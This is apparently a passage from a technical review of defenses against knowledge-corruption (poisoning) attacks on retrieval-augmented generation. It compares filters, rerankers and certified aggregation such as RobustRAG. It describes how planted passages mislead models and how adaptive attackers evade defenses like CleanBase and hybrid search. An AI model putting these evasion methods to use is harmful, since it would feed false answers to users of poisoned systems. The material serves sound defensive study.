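| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Natural Questions | 73% | 1.8% | 91% / 73% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 24% | 4.0% | 94% / 28% |

The white-box version evades similarity filtering more often, although it isn't designed to, because it tunes each passage to the retriever separately and the added tokens make the passages less similar. GMTP detects those tokens, so the two filters have roughly opposite weaknesses.

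CleanBase had a false-positive rate of 1.8% on Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million documents. It flagged about 48,000 benign documents and about 450 malicious ones, so roughly 99% of what it removed was benign. An operator could not realistically check the flagged documents by hand.

CleanBase adds nothing to the time it takes to answer a question. Scanning FiQA's 57,638 documents took one minute, though a growing collection would need repeated scans. CleanBase depends much more on the choice of embedding model than TrustRAG does. On Natural Questions, it missed 10% of black-box PoisonedRAG documents with the default model, 42% with Contriever and 93% with ANCE.

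Jin and colleagues also prove upper bounds on both error rates, but these bounds give little assurance in practice. Their example allows up to 1% of unrelated pairs to pass the threshold, and at 1% the bound on the false positive rate is far above 100%.

### Attacks that plant one passage

If the attacker plants only one malicious passage per question, that passage has no near-copies, so there is no group to find. The table compares PoisonedRAG's attack success rate in this case with no defense and with TrustRAG's first stage alone.

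| Model | Natural Questions: none / first stage | HotpotQA: none / first stage | MS MARCO: none / first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 51% / 40% | 68% / 54% | 43% / 44% |
| GPT-4o | 39% / 35% | 48% / 46% | 24% / 24% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 73% / 50% | 81% / 47% | 70% / 47% |

The filter makes little difference for Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o, as Zhou and colleagues intended. In such cases, the first stage keeps nearly every passage to avoid losing benign ones and leaves the malicious one to the second stage. The larger drops for Llama are doubtful on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Success rates of 73% and 70% are hardly plausible there because, according to the paper's retrieval figures, the planted passage reached the model for only about 54% of questions on Natural Questions and 46% on MS MARCO.

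CleanBase cannot detect planted passages when there are only one or two, because it defines a clique as at least three. On FiQA, it did not reduce the ASR in these cases. Kim, Lee and Koo report an ASR of 20% for RAGDefender with one planted passage on HotpotQA, but they give no undefended rate for comparison.

Jin and colleagues argue that this evasion makes the attack less effective, because fewer passages persuade the model less often. On FiQA, going from five passages to two lowered the undefended ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29%. The argument holds for PoisonedRAG but not for attacks designed to succeed with a single passage, such as the one Zhao and colleagues tested. *DenialRAG* also describes a single-passage attack and tests TrustRAG among other defenses.

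### Attacks that vary the wording

Attackers can also express the same claim differently in each passage they plant. Zhou and colleagues tested this by planting five passages per question that varied in meaning, logic and style. On HotpotQA, these made up 88% of the retrieved passages before the first stage and 50% after it. The share of ordinary PoisonedRAG passages fell from 99% to 1%.

Varying the passages made the system retrieve fewer of them on the other two datasets. They filled 29% of the slots on Natural Questions and 20% on MS MARCO, compared with 48% and 36% for ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot easily get past the filter and still mislead the model. Their HotpotQA result only partly supports this, since the system retrieved the varied passages there almost as often as ordinary ones. Full TrustRAG had an ASR of 18% against the varied passages and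 4% against ordinary ones. Removing the first stage raised the ASR against the varied passages only to 22%.

Jin and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers against CleanBase. The black-box attacker had a language model reword the passages to make them as different as possible. The white-box attacker knew the detector's embedding model and directly reduced the similarity between passages while keeping each one close to the question. The results below are averages over six datasets.

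| Adaptive attacker | Malicious documents missed | ASR, no defense | ASR with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, rewording | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| White-box, reducing similarity | 96% | 39% | 37% |

Without a defense, the unmodified attacks had average success rates of 53% and 49%. The white-box attacker's changes therefore lower its success rate by about ten percentage points but make CleanBase almost useless against it. On HotpotQA, this attacker succeeded on 77% of questions with or without the defense.

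RAGDefender did better in its own adaptive tests on MS MARCO, with two malicious passages for every benign one. When the attacker minimized the similarity between malicious passages, RAGDefender reduced the ASR from 97% to 15%. The ASR with RAGDefender was 12% when the attacker used synonyms and 8% when the attacker paraphrased. In another test, on Natural Questions, the attacker planted several groups of passages that each supported a different wrong answer, and RAGDefender reduced the ASR from 99% to 18%.

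The difference is probably due in part to design. CleanBase needs similarities above a fixed threshold, while RAGDefender only needs the malicious passages to be more alike than the few benign ones retrieved with them. But Kim, Lee and Koo do not report how far the attacker managed to lower the similarity, so their test may have been easier. They leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

### Benign passages that resemble one another

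Five news sites may carry the same agency report, and a company's contracts may share most of their wording, so similarity is not evidence of an attack. If three similar articles correctly say that Sam Altman runs OpenAI and one planted passage names Tim Cook, a filter that removes similar passages discards the true articles and leaves the model with the false passage.

Jin and colleagues measured this kind of loss for TrustRAG, a competitor to their own method, with no attack. The share of relevant documents that reached the model fell from 48% to 36% on Natural Questions and from 52% to 36% on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA share fell by nearly a third, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the filter removed 18% of benign passages on that dataset. The two setups may differ, but one would expect this gap if relevant passages resemble one another more than irrelevant ones do.

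CleanBase barely changed the same measure, leaving it at 48% and 51%. Jin and colleagues say this is because other documents usually contain the same information as the ones removed. However, CleanBase deletes every document in a clique without keeping one copy, so a fact that appears only in three near-identical documents would disappear from the collection.

To test for such losses, Jin and colleagues sampled benign documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question about each. On Natural Questions, the system retrieved the right document for 94% of these questions before CleanBase cleaned the collection and 93% afterward. The test is limited because PromptGuard, one of the other detectors, flagged so many documents that it accounted for nearly the whole sample, and few of the questions concerned documents that CleanBase had removed.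 On SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, the retrieval rate fell further, from 100% to 78%.

Natural repetition varies between collections, so a threshold that works on Wikipedia may fail on legal or medical files. In exploratory tests of a different attack and detector, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that detection difficulty varied by a factor of 13 to 62 between collections.

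## Hardening the retriever and reranking its results

Filters remove some passages after the retriever has ranked them. Other defenses change the ranking itself so that malicious passages are less likely to reach the model. An operator can change the question, the number of passages retrieved, how the retriever scores them, or the order of the results.

### Rewording the question

Attackers write malicious passages for one wording of a question, so a different wording might not retrieve them. Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defense against PoisonedRAG. They kept the malicious passages matched to the original wording and had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question, such as "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" The system then retrieved five passages for each paraphrase and answered it.

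| Dataset | Version of PoisonedRAG | ASR: original / reworded | Poison fraction: original / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Black-box | 97% / 87% | 96% / 83% |
| Natural Questions | White-box | 97% / 93% | 100% / 94% |
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 99% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 94% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
| MS MARCO | Black-box | 91% / 79% | 89% / 70% |
| MS MARCO | White-box | 90% / 81% | 94% / 80% |

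Rewording the question lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 4 to 12 points. On HotpotQA, malicious passages still filled every slot, so the small drop there must have arisen after retrieval, perhaps because the language model also received the reworded question. The weak effect is expected because embedding retrievers learn to give similar vectors to questions with the same meaning. A better retriever should make this defense even weaker.

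Pathmanathan and colleagues reworded the documents instead, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This worked against optimized tokens but failed when the attacker had added the question or written a fluent document. Rewording a whole collection is also expensive, so Zou and colleagues did not try it.

An older idea is to search with different questions that have the same answer. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of an attacker who changes Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page. A question about his mother may lead to her page, which still has the correct answer. Their method works as follows:

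1. Have GPT-3 write about ten new questions that differ as much as possible from the original but share its answer.
2. Retrieve 100 passages for the original question and 100 for each new one.
3. Answer the original question from each set of passages. Treat an answer as confident if it appears in more than five passages of its set.
4. Keep the answer from the original set if it is confident. Otherwise, take a majority vote among the confident answers from the other sets.

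Weller and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing the correct answer throughout entire Wikipedia pages with another name, date or number. They used only questions the model had answered correctly before the attack. With 100 altered pages per question, the defense raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 13.8% to 33.2%. The largest gain on Natural Questions was 14 points.

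The method works only if the correct answer appears on many pages, and Weller and colleagues expect it to work less well for people and places that the collection rarely mentions. The confidence rule is also easy to exploit. Six retrieved passages naming Tim Cook could make the wrong answer count as confident, and the system would then ignore the results of the new questions.

### Retrieving more passages

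Retrieving more passages is a simple way to make persuasion harder, because it lowers the fraction of results that are poisoned. Five malicious passages make up 100% of the results when the system retrieves 5 passages, 50% when it retrieves 10, and 10% when it retrieves 50.

Retrieving more passages helps, but not enough. On HotpotQA, raising k from 5 to 50 cut the attack success rate (ASR) of black-box PoisonedRAG from 99% to 41%, and Zou and colleagues found that the white-box version fell from 94% to 43%. Reducing the fraction of poisoned passages tenfold therefore cut the ASR by only a little more than half. The ASR rose again when the attacker planted more passages, and longer prompts cost more to process.

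A larger k also makes the retrieval condition easier to meet. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) compared 432 system configurations and found that retrieving more passages increased the chance of including a malicious one. This matters most when the attacker plants a single passage. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), a single planted passage reached the top five for 76.8% of questions and the top ten for 84.6%. Moving from five passages to ten would therefore help only if the retrieved passage's chance of persuading the model fell by more than about 9% in relative terms.

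A larger collection also contains more benign passages that compete with the malicious one. When Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the malicious passage's top-ten rate fell from 86.4% to 74.2% and the ASR fell from 59.8% to 41.5%.

### RAGPart: averaging the vectors of fragments

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defenses that change how the retriever scores documents. The first, RAGPart, makes use of the way retrievers learn. Contriever, for example, trains on pairs made up of a document and a random part of it, and learns to give the two similar vectors. Most parts of a relevant document should therefore match the question fairly well. If an attacker adds optimized text to an irrelevant document, only the parts with that text should match. RAGPart works as follows:

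1. Cut each document into n fragments and turn each fragment into a vector.
2. Average the vectors of every possible combination of m fragments.
3. Build one index per combination. For example, one index holds the average of fragments 1 and 2 for every document. Retrieve the top k documents from each index.
4. Give the model the k documents that appear in the most lists.

Suppose n is 3, m is 2, and a document needs a similarity of 0.60 to be included in a list. If the retriever compares vectors by their dot product, an averaged vector's similarity equals the mean of the similarities of the vectors that were averaged. The figures below are invented.

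| Document | Similarity of each fragment | Similarity of each pair | Lists it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on Sam Altman's appointment | 0.76, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.67 | 3 of 3 |
| Apple's results, with optimized text in one fragment | 0.94, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.52, 0.15 | 0 of 3 |
| False article saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI | 0.80, 0.76, 0.70 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.73 | 3 of 3 |

Averaging dilutes the optimized text in the second document. It does nothing against the third, because every fragment of that article is about who runs OpenAI.

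The order of the steps matters because if the system joined the text of two fragments before embedding it, the optimized text could dominate both pairs that contain it. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this simpler version on FiQA with n = 5 and m = 3, it still retrieved fluent malicious documents for 57% to 77% of questions, depending on the retriever, compared with 4% to 14% for RAGPart.

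Those settings give ten combinations. Suppose one bad fragment is too diluted to matter, but two are enough to spoil a combination. The vote then holds if a document has two bad fragments, which spoil three of the ten combinations, but fails if it has three, which spoil seven. The paper offers this count as a sufficient condition under its assumptions, but it is not a full guarantee, because a malicious document only has to rank in the top k, not win the vote.

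### RAGMask: hiding segments of a document

RAGMask, the second defense, works on the retrieved documents. It retrieves more documents than the model will receive, then hides one short segment of a document at a time and measures the document's similarity to the question again. If hiding a segment lowers the similarity by at least a threshold δ, RAGMask deletes that segment. It then scores the shortened documents and passes the best ones to the model.

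Suppose the Apple document has a similarity of 0.80, and hiding its optimized text lowers this to 0.45. RAGMask deletes the text, and the document drops out of the results. But hiding the sentence that names the chief executive in a genuine article would also lower the similarity. GMTP, described earlier, looks for influential words too, but it removes a passage only if those words fit badly with the text around them. RAGMask has no such check, so it can delete the sentence that makes a document useful.

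The table gives results for Natural Questions, with RAGPart at n = 5 and m = 3. The attack is the fluent rewrite of irrelevant documents, which was the hardest to stop in most of the tests. "Malicious retrieved" is the share of questions for which the results included at least one malicious document. The paper calls this the attack success rate, but it measures only retrieval, since no language model answered the questions.

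| Retriever | Relevant document found: no defense / RAGPart / RAGMask | Malicious retrieved: no defense / RAGPart / RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% / 54% / 69% | 91% / 6% / 8% |
| ANCE | 55% / 18% / 35% | 79% / 3% / 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% / 76% / 80% | 81% / 7% / 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% / 49% / 59% | 70% / 5% / 7% |

Both defenses block most of these documents, but they also lose many relevant ones. Averaged over the four retrievers, the share of questions with a relevant document fell from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. The paper calls the loss minimal, which is hard to accept. It also labels the two sets of RAGMask results with different segment lengths, so they may not describe the same configuration.

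The threshold δ controls the trade-off between retrieving relevant documents and blocking malicious ones. Without a defense, the system retrieved a relevant document for 74% of FiQA questions and a malicious one for 95%. With ten-token segments and δ at 0.01, RAGMask reduced these rates to 66% and 7%. Raising δ to 0.1 brought the relevant rate back to 74% but increased the malicious rate to 49%. The paper does not explain why the malicious rate was still only 57% at a δ of 0.5, where RAGMask should delete almost nothing.

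With Multilingual E5, giving the attacker 100 optimization steps instead of 30 raised the attack's retrieval rate from 16% to 90% when there was no defense, but neither defense let through more than 6%. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes against the defenses. They argue that beating RAGPart would require fragment vectors of unusual length, which a separate check could detect.

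RAGPart does most of its computation in advance, creating ten vectors for each document instead of one, but it also runs ten searches per question. RAGMask needs no extra index, but it reruns the retriever for each segment it hides. With 20 candidates of 200 tokens each and ten-token segments, it makes 400 extra runs per question.

### ProGRank: testing how stable a match is

In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) adjust the documents' scores without changing the documents. They reason that an optimized passage may owe its high similarity to a few fragile features, while a benign passage matches the question in many ways. Small random disturbances should therefore affect the optimized passage more.

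ProGRank repeats each comparison 20 times, hiding random words and switching off random parts of the retriever each time. In each run r it computes a gradient gᵣ, which describes how the similarity would change if the values in one small layer of the retriever changed. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

Rep = ‖average of gᵣ‖ / √(average of ‖gᵣ‖²)

If every run gives the same gradient, Rep is 1. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so Rep is 0.71. The first penalty is −log(Rep), which is 0 in the first case and about 0.35 in the second. A second penalty, capped at 6, rises when some runs stray far from the average gradient. The final score is

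new score = similarity − w × (first penalty + second penalty)

The weight w is meant to be close to 1 for passages near the top of the ranking and close to 0 for the rest. The formula cannot do this because it applies a sigmoid function to the difference between two cosine similarities. Differences of 0.2 and -0.2 give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so every passage receives roughly half its penalty.

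The penalties can also outweigh the similarity. If the least stable runs differ from the average gradient by a quarter of that gradient's length, the second penalty is about 1.9, and half of that is almost as large as the maximum similarity of 1.

Yin and colleagues tested three attacks on 100 questions per dataset. Each result below is an average over the three attacks. An attack counts as successful only if the response contained the target answer and not the correct one.

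| Dataset | ASR, no defense | ASR, ProGRank | ASR, attacker adapts to ProGRank | Accuracy under attack: no defense / ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88% | 1% | 3% | 1% / 39% |
| Natural Questions | 68% | 0% | 2% | 17% / 38% |
| MS MARCO | 80% | 3% | 5% | 8% / 45% |

These success rates are among the lowest for any defense that acts on ranking, and they held up in the adaptive test. But the setting was easier than a real search. Each question had a pool of only 50 benign passages plus the malicious ones, and Yin and colleagues leave larger collections to future work. Their version of PoisonedRAG also used 30 optimized tokens per passage, which suits a defense that looks for fragile matches. They acknowledge that ProGRank targets optimized text and that other malicious passages may be stable. A plain false statement needs no optimization and may well be as stable as a true one.

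ProGRank had a mixed effect on accuracy when there was no attack. A standard score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, and a similar measure fell from 0.24 to 0.20 on MS MARCO. Exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, though with a wide margin of error. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question on average, compared with 14.6 for GMTP and 0.9 for GRADA, a graph-based reranker. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often against GRADA, at rates of 3% to 9%, but its accuracy under attack on Natural Questions was 57%, compared with ProGRank's 38%.

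### Mixing keyword and embedding search

Text optimized for an embedding retriever need not contain the words of the question. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid search combines both kinds of score:

score = α × (embedding score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score)

The embedding and keyword scores are first rescaled from 0 to 1 for each question. With α, the weight on the embedding score, set to 0.7, an optimized passage with an embedding score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.73. A benign passage with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.83 and ranks above it.

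*Semantic Chameleon* tested hybrid search against an attack that needs two planted documents to reach the model together. The table shows how often both were in the top five. The hybrid results were the same with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Collection | What the attacker optimized for | Embedding search alone | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange (technical questions and answers) | Embedding search | 38% of 50 attacks | 0% of 50 attacks |
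| Security Stack Exchange, 2,000-document sample | Both kinds of search | Not tested | 100% of 25 attacks |
| Wikipedia, 2,000-document sample | Embedding search | 100% of 25 attacks | 100% of 25 attacks |

Hybrid search stopped every attack in the first row but none in the other two. The paper counts all the Wikipedia attacks as failures because it also requires planted documents to stay out of the results for ordinary questions, and they appeared for more than 90% of those questions. That requirement matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but failing it doesn't protect a defender whose system has retrieved both documents for the target question.

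The same requirement affects the paper's main conclusion, that hybrid search makes attacks much harder even when the attacker knows about it. The paper compares a 38% success rate for attacks on embedding search with 20% to 44% for an informed attacker against hybrid search. But the 38% counts only retrieval, while the other figures also require the documents to stay hidden. By the stricter measure, the original attack succeeded 6% of the time, so the informed attacker did better against hybrid search than the uninformed one did against embedding search alone. The smaller collection may explain part of the difference.

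The paper recommends setting α at 0.5 or lower, but in its own tests the informed attacker did better at lower values, succeeding 44% of the time at 0.3, 36% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.7. A lower α gives keywords more weight, which helps an attacker who can include the right ones.

Black-box PoisonedRAG passages contain the whole question, so they should score very well in keyword search. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that two randomly chosen words from the question were enough to get planted text into hybrid results for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries. Embedding search was not safe either. One small embedding model retrieved text containing the full question every time on both datasets. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* did find that embedding retrievers were generally more robust than BM25. Hybrid search therefore helps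 against text optimized only for embeddings, but helps much less against text that uses the question's own words.

### Rereading the results with a cross-encoder

An embedding retriever is fast because it computes passage vectors in advance, but it must therefore compress each passage before anyone asks a question.

A *cross-encoder* takes the question and one passage together as input and outputs a relevance score. Because it can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage, it can detect, for example, that a passage mentions OpenAI and a chief executive, but of a different company. Its scores depend on the question, so they can't be computed in advance, and scoring 2.7 million passages would take 2.7 million runs for every question. Systems therefore use it only to rerank a short list from the embedding retriever.

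Qian measured how reranking and hybrid search affect a fluent attack that plants one passage per question. The test covered 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 361,000 passages. The model received the top five passages, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's answer endorsed the attacker's. The last column is the ASR divided by the top-five rate.

| Search method | Malicious passage in top five | In top ten | ASR | Persuasion, given retrieval |
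|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Embedding search and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% | 76% |

The persuasion rate hardly changes once the malicious passage is retrieved, so reranking and hybrid search seem to reduce the ASR only by keeping the passage out of the top results. Even the best combination let it into the top five for more than half of the questions.

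Larger rerankers helped a little more. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, produced the 73.2% top-ten rate above and adds 120 milliseconds per question. Models with 33 million and 220 million parameters reduced the rate to 68.9% and 68.4%, but the 220-million-parameter model took almost three times as long as the smallest.

When the attacker took the smallest reranker into account, the top-ten rate rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, which undid about half of the reranker's effect. Against hybrid search and reranking together, the rate rose from 67.3% to 71.6%. Ranking high under several methods at once is evidently harder than ranking high under one. Qian did not run the adaptive attack against the larger rerankers.

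### Why chunking can break up an attack

Many experiments treat a planted document as one unit, but most real systems would split it into chunks. A split may separate the text that matches the question from the text that states the false answer. The first chunk then ranks well but doesn't contain the false answer, and the second may never reach the model. A reranker further weakens the attack because it gives a low score to a chunk that repeats the question without answering it.

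Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared a simple retriever with a system that also used chunking and reranking. With GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13% on Natural Questions, from 88% to 17% on HotpotQA and from 85% to 15% on MS MARCO. When they split PoisonedRAG's documents into chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio of the best chunk's similarity to the whole document's similarity was only 0.32.

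The fall is much larger than the one Qian measured with a reranker alone, so chunking may account for most of it. It is unclear why the median ratio was only about 0.7 even with 512-character chunks, because PoisonedRAG's passages are short (five total hundreds of tokens) and many should fit into one or two chunks. Chunking may not protect as well against short passages.

It also depends on the attacker not expecting it. An attack that Nie and colleagues built for chunking and reranking kept success rates of 92%, 92% and 89% on the three datasets. Smaller chunks, of 128 characters, lowered the rates to between 80% and 86%. The rates fell to between 70% and 78% when the system embedded the whole document before dividing it, because each chunk's vector then also reflected the text around it.

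### False passages that answer the question directly

Rerankers learn to score passages higher when they answer the question clearly and make sense on their own. This works against gibberish, repeated questions and broken fragments, but a well-written false passage can still score highly because it is also clear and self-contained.

Checking relevance more carefully does not solve the problem of knowledge corruption. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against CRAG, a system that uses a separate model to judge the relevance of each retrieved passage. The black-box attack still succeeded on 78% of Natural Questions, 76% of HotpotQA and 74% of MS MARCO questions, because the malicious passages were relevant to the questions.

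Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest training retrievers on more examples of passages that look right but are not. This training may help with passages that only resemble an answer, but not with those that give a false answer. For the question about OpenAI, a reranker may even rank a short passage naming Tim Cook above a long, accurate article that mentions Sam Altman only in its fourth paragraph.

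## Answering from each passage separately and certifying the result

The defenses described so far are meant to keep malicious passages from reaching the model, but each lets some through. RobustRAG instead assumes that a few will get through and limits how far they can change the answer. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a second step combines the answers. Even a very persuasive "Tim Cook" passage can corrupt only one of the ten separate answers.

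*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG as the first RAG defense with a *certificate*, a proof that covers every possible attack within a stated limit. An early version, presented at a machine learning workshop in 2024, always isolated single passages, while the later one can also put passages into small groups. The final paper appeared in March 2026 at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

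### What the certificate covers

The attacker may place up to k' malicious passages among the k that the model receives, write anything in them and choose their ranks. The attacker also knows the model, the defense, the collection and the question, but cannot change the benign passages. Each malicious passage pushes the lowest-ranked benign one out of the results, so the top k − k' benign passages always remain. If one of ten passages is malicious, the model still receives the nine highest-ranked benign ones.

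For each question, let a be the correct answer and M(r, a) a score for the quality of a response r. The defense is *τ-robust* on that question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ it could give with up to k' malicious passages

In question answering, M is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The best provable τ for a question is therefore also 1 or 0, and its average over a set of questions is the *certified accuracy*. A certified accuracy of 38% means that for 38% of the questions, no malicious text can remove the correct answer from the response, so an attack cannot make the system refuse to answer them either. The response could still name both Sam Altman and somebody else.

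An ordinary attack test cannot establish such a figure, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A proof has to account for every passage an attacker could write, and there are infinitely many. Xiang and colleagues designed the combining step so that, for some questions, all these passages can lead to only a limited number of final responses, and a program can check each one.

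The check needs the benign passages and the correct answer. An operator has neither for a live question, so certified accuracy measures performance on a test set and cannot show that an individual answer is safe.

### Isolation and majority voting

RobustRAG first divides the k passages into groups of ω consecutively ranked passages, which gives m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups. Each passage belongs to one group, so k' malicious passages can corrupt at most k' groups. By default, ω = 1, so each passage forms its own group.

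The certificate is easiest to see for multiple-choice questions, where each passage produces one vote and the most popular option wins. Count the votes from the benign passages alone. The result is safe if

(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > k'

because k' malicious passages can add at most k' votes to the runner-up. Suppose that, of nine benign passages, six lead to "Sam Altman", two to "Mira Murati" (who briefly held the post in 2023) and one to no answer. The lead is four votes, and one malicious passage can reduce it only to three.

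Each additional malicious passage adds a malicious vote and displaces a benign one. If a second malicious passage displaces a vote for Altman, the benign count is 5 for Altman and 2 for Murati, and the lead of three still exceeds k' = 2. If a third displaces another vote for Altman, the benign count is 4 to 2, and the three malicious votes for Murati make her the winner by 5 to 4.

When five of the ten passages are malicious, no question can have a certificate. A certificate requires a lead of more than five votes, and the five benign passages can produce a lead of at most five.

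### Counting keywords

Majority voting does not work when the model writes its answers freely, because "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Altman" would count as different options. Xiang and colleagues therefore count words instead of whole answers:

1. Have the model answer the question from each group of passages, or reply that it does not know. Let n be the number of groups that produce an answer.
2. Extract the informative words from each answer (mainly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives), along with phrases made of neighboring informative words.
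3. Count how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer has no effect.
4. Keep every keyword whose count is at least μ = min(α × n, β).
5. Sort the remaining keywords alphabetically and have the model answer the question from this list, without the passages.

The two parameters adjust the filter to the number of passages that produce an answer. When most do, β caps the threshold. When few do, α lowers it so that the filter does not delete everything. Sorting the keywords keeps the attacker from influencing their order, so each set of keywords gives one prompt. Each prompt then gives one response because the model always chooses the most likely next token.

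For short answers, the defaults are α = 0.2 and β = 3. Suppose there are ten passages, one of them malicious, and that all ten produce an answer. Seven benign answers name Sam Altman, one names Mira Murati and one names Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive. Treat each name as a single keyword. The threshold is min(0.2 × 10, 3) = 2, and there are three possibilities for a keyword:

- "Sam Altman" has a count of seven and always stays, because the attacker can raise a count but not lower it. The same is true of any word in at least two benign answers.
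- "Tim Cook" is in no benign answer. The malicious answer can raise its count only to one, so it never enters the list.
- "Mira Murati" and "Greg Brockman" each have a count of one. If the malicious answer includes either name, its count rises to two and it stays. The attacker therefore decides whether each of these names is on the list.

The attacker's millions of possible texts can produce only four lists: Altman alone, Altman with either of the others, or all three. The certification program runs the model on all four. If every reply contains "Sam Altman", the program certifies the question. Fifteen words of the third kind would produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 lists, and Xiang and colleagues count any question with more lists than that as uncertified.

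### How more malicious passages defeat the keyword filter

Two malicious passages are enough to defeat the defense in the example above, because both can produce "Tim Cook", which raises its count to two and puts it on the list. An operator can prevent this by raising the thresholds, but then the correct answer has to appear in more of the benign answers. The table assumes ten passages that all produce an answer. Xiang and colleagues used the second pair of thresholds for biographies.

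| α and β | Malicious passages | Count at which a word always stays | Counts that let the attacker decide | Can a word from no benign answer enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 3 | 1 | 2 or more | 1 | No |
| 0.2 and 3 | 2 | 2 or more | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| 0.4 and 4 | 2 | 4 or more | 2 or 3 | No |
| 0.4 and 4 | 3 | 4 or more | 1 to 3 | No |
| 0.4 and 4 | 4 | 4 or more | 0 to 3 | Yes |

The filter also weakens when benign passages contain nothing useful. If only four of the nine benign passages produce an answer, the malicious passage brings n to five and the threshold falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so "Tim Cook" enters the list with a count of one.

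The certification procedure printed in the paper does not handle this case, because it considers only words that occur in benign answers. If the code used in the experiments has the same gap, the certified accuracy of keyword aggregation is somewhat too high. The code may not have this gap, since Xiang and colleagues say that higher thresholds help because fewer malicious keywords survive them, which suggests that they took such words into account.

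### Adding up probabilities token by token

A list of keywords is enough for a name or a date, but a biography would lose the connections between its facts. The second method, decoding aggregation, combines the passages while the model is writing:

1. Set aside any passage from which the model would almost certainly reply that it does not know.
2. For each remaining passage, compute the probability of every possible next token.
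3. Add up each token's probabilities across the passages. Call the two highest totals p₁ and p₂.
4. If p₁ − p₂ is greater than a threshold η, write the top token. Otherwise, write the token that the model would choose with no passages at all.
5. Repeat until the answer is complete.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, whatever its text says. The gap between the two highest totals from the benign passages alone determines what the attacker can do at that token.

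| Gap A − B | Next token |
|---|---|
| More than η + k' | Always the top token |
| At most η + k', but more than the difference between η and k' | Either the top token or the model's own choice without passages |
| More than 0, but at most η − k' | Always the model's own choice without passages |
| Anything else | Possibly the attacker's token, so there is no certificate |

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0. With one malicious passage, the rule then requires a gap of more than 1 at every token. If the benign totals for the first token are 6.5 for "Sam" and 1.5 for "Mira", the gap is 5 and the attacker cannot change the token. If the gap at any later token is only 0.8, the whole answer cannot be certified.

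A higher η makes certification easier. With η = 4 and one malicious passage, the top token is certain when the gap is more than 5, the model's own choice is certain when the gap is at most 3, and both are possible in between. The attacker's token cannot appear in any of these cases. But a higher η also makes the model rely more on its own knowledge and less on the passages, which works only if that knowledge is good. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B, one of the models tested, answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly but only 8% of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news. Accordingly, when there were several malicious passages, a higher η sometimes improved certified accuracy on Natural Questions but not on RealtimeQA.

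Each token with two possible outcomes doubles the number of responses to check, so ten such tokens give up to 1,024 responses. Some biographies had too many to score, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 instead. The worst response in a sample may be better than the worst overall, so the figures for these biographies are estimates, not proven minimums.

### Certified accuracy and measured attacks

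Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each dataset, with ten passages from Google Search and one malicious passage. The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by certified accuracy.

| Model and method | RealtimeQA, multiple choice (by voting) | RealtimeQA, short answers | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 81% / 71% | 71% / 38% | 61% / 26% |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | same as above | 62% / 37% | 62% / 29% |
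| Llama 2 (7B), keywords | 78% / 69% | 64% / 34% | 56% / 31% |
| Llama 2 (7B), decoding | same as above | 61% / 31% | 53% / 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 76% / 70% | 56% / 38% | 54% / 37% |

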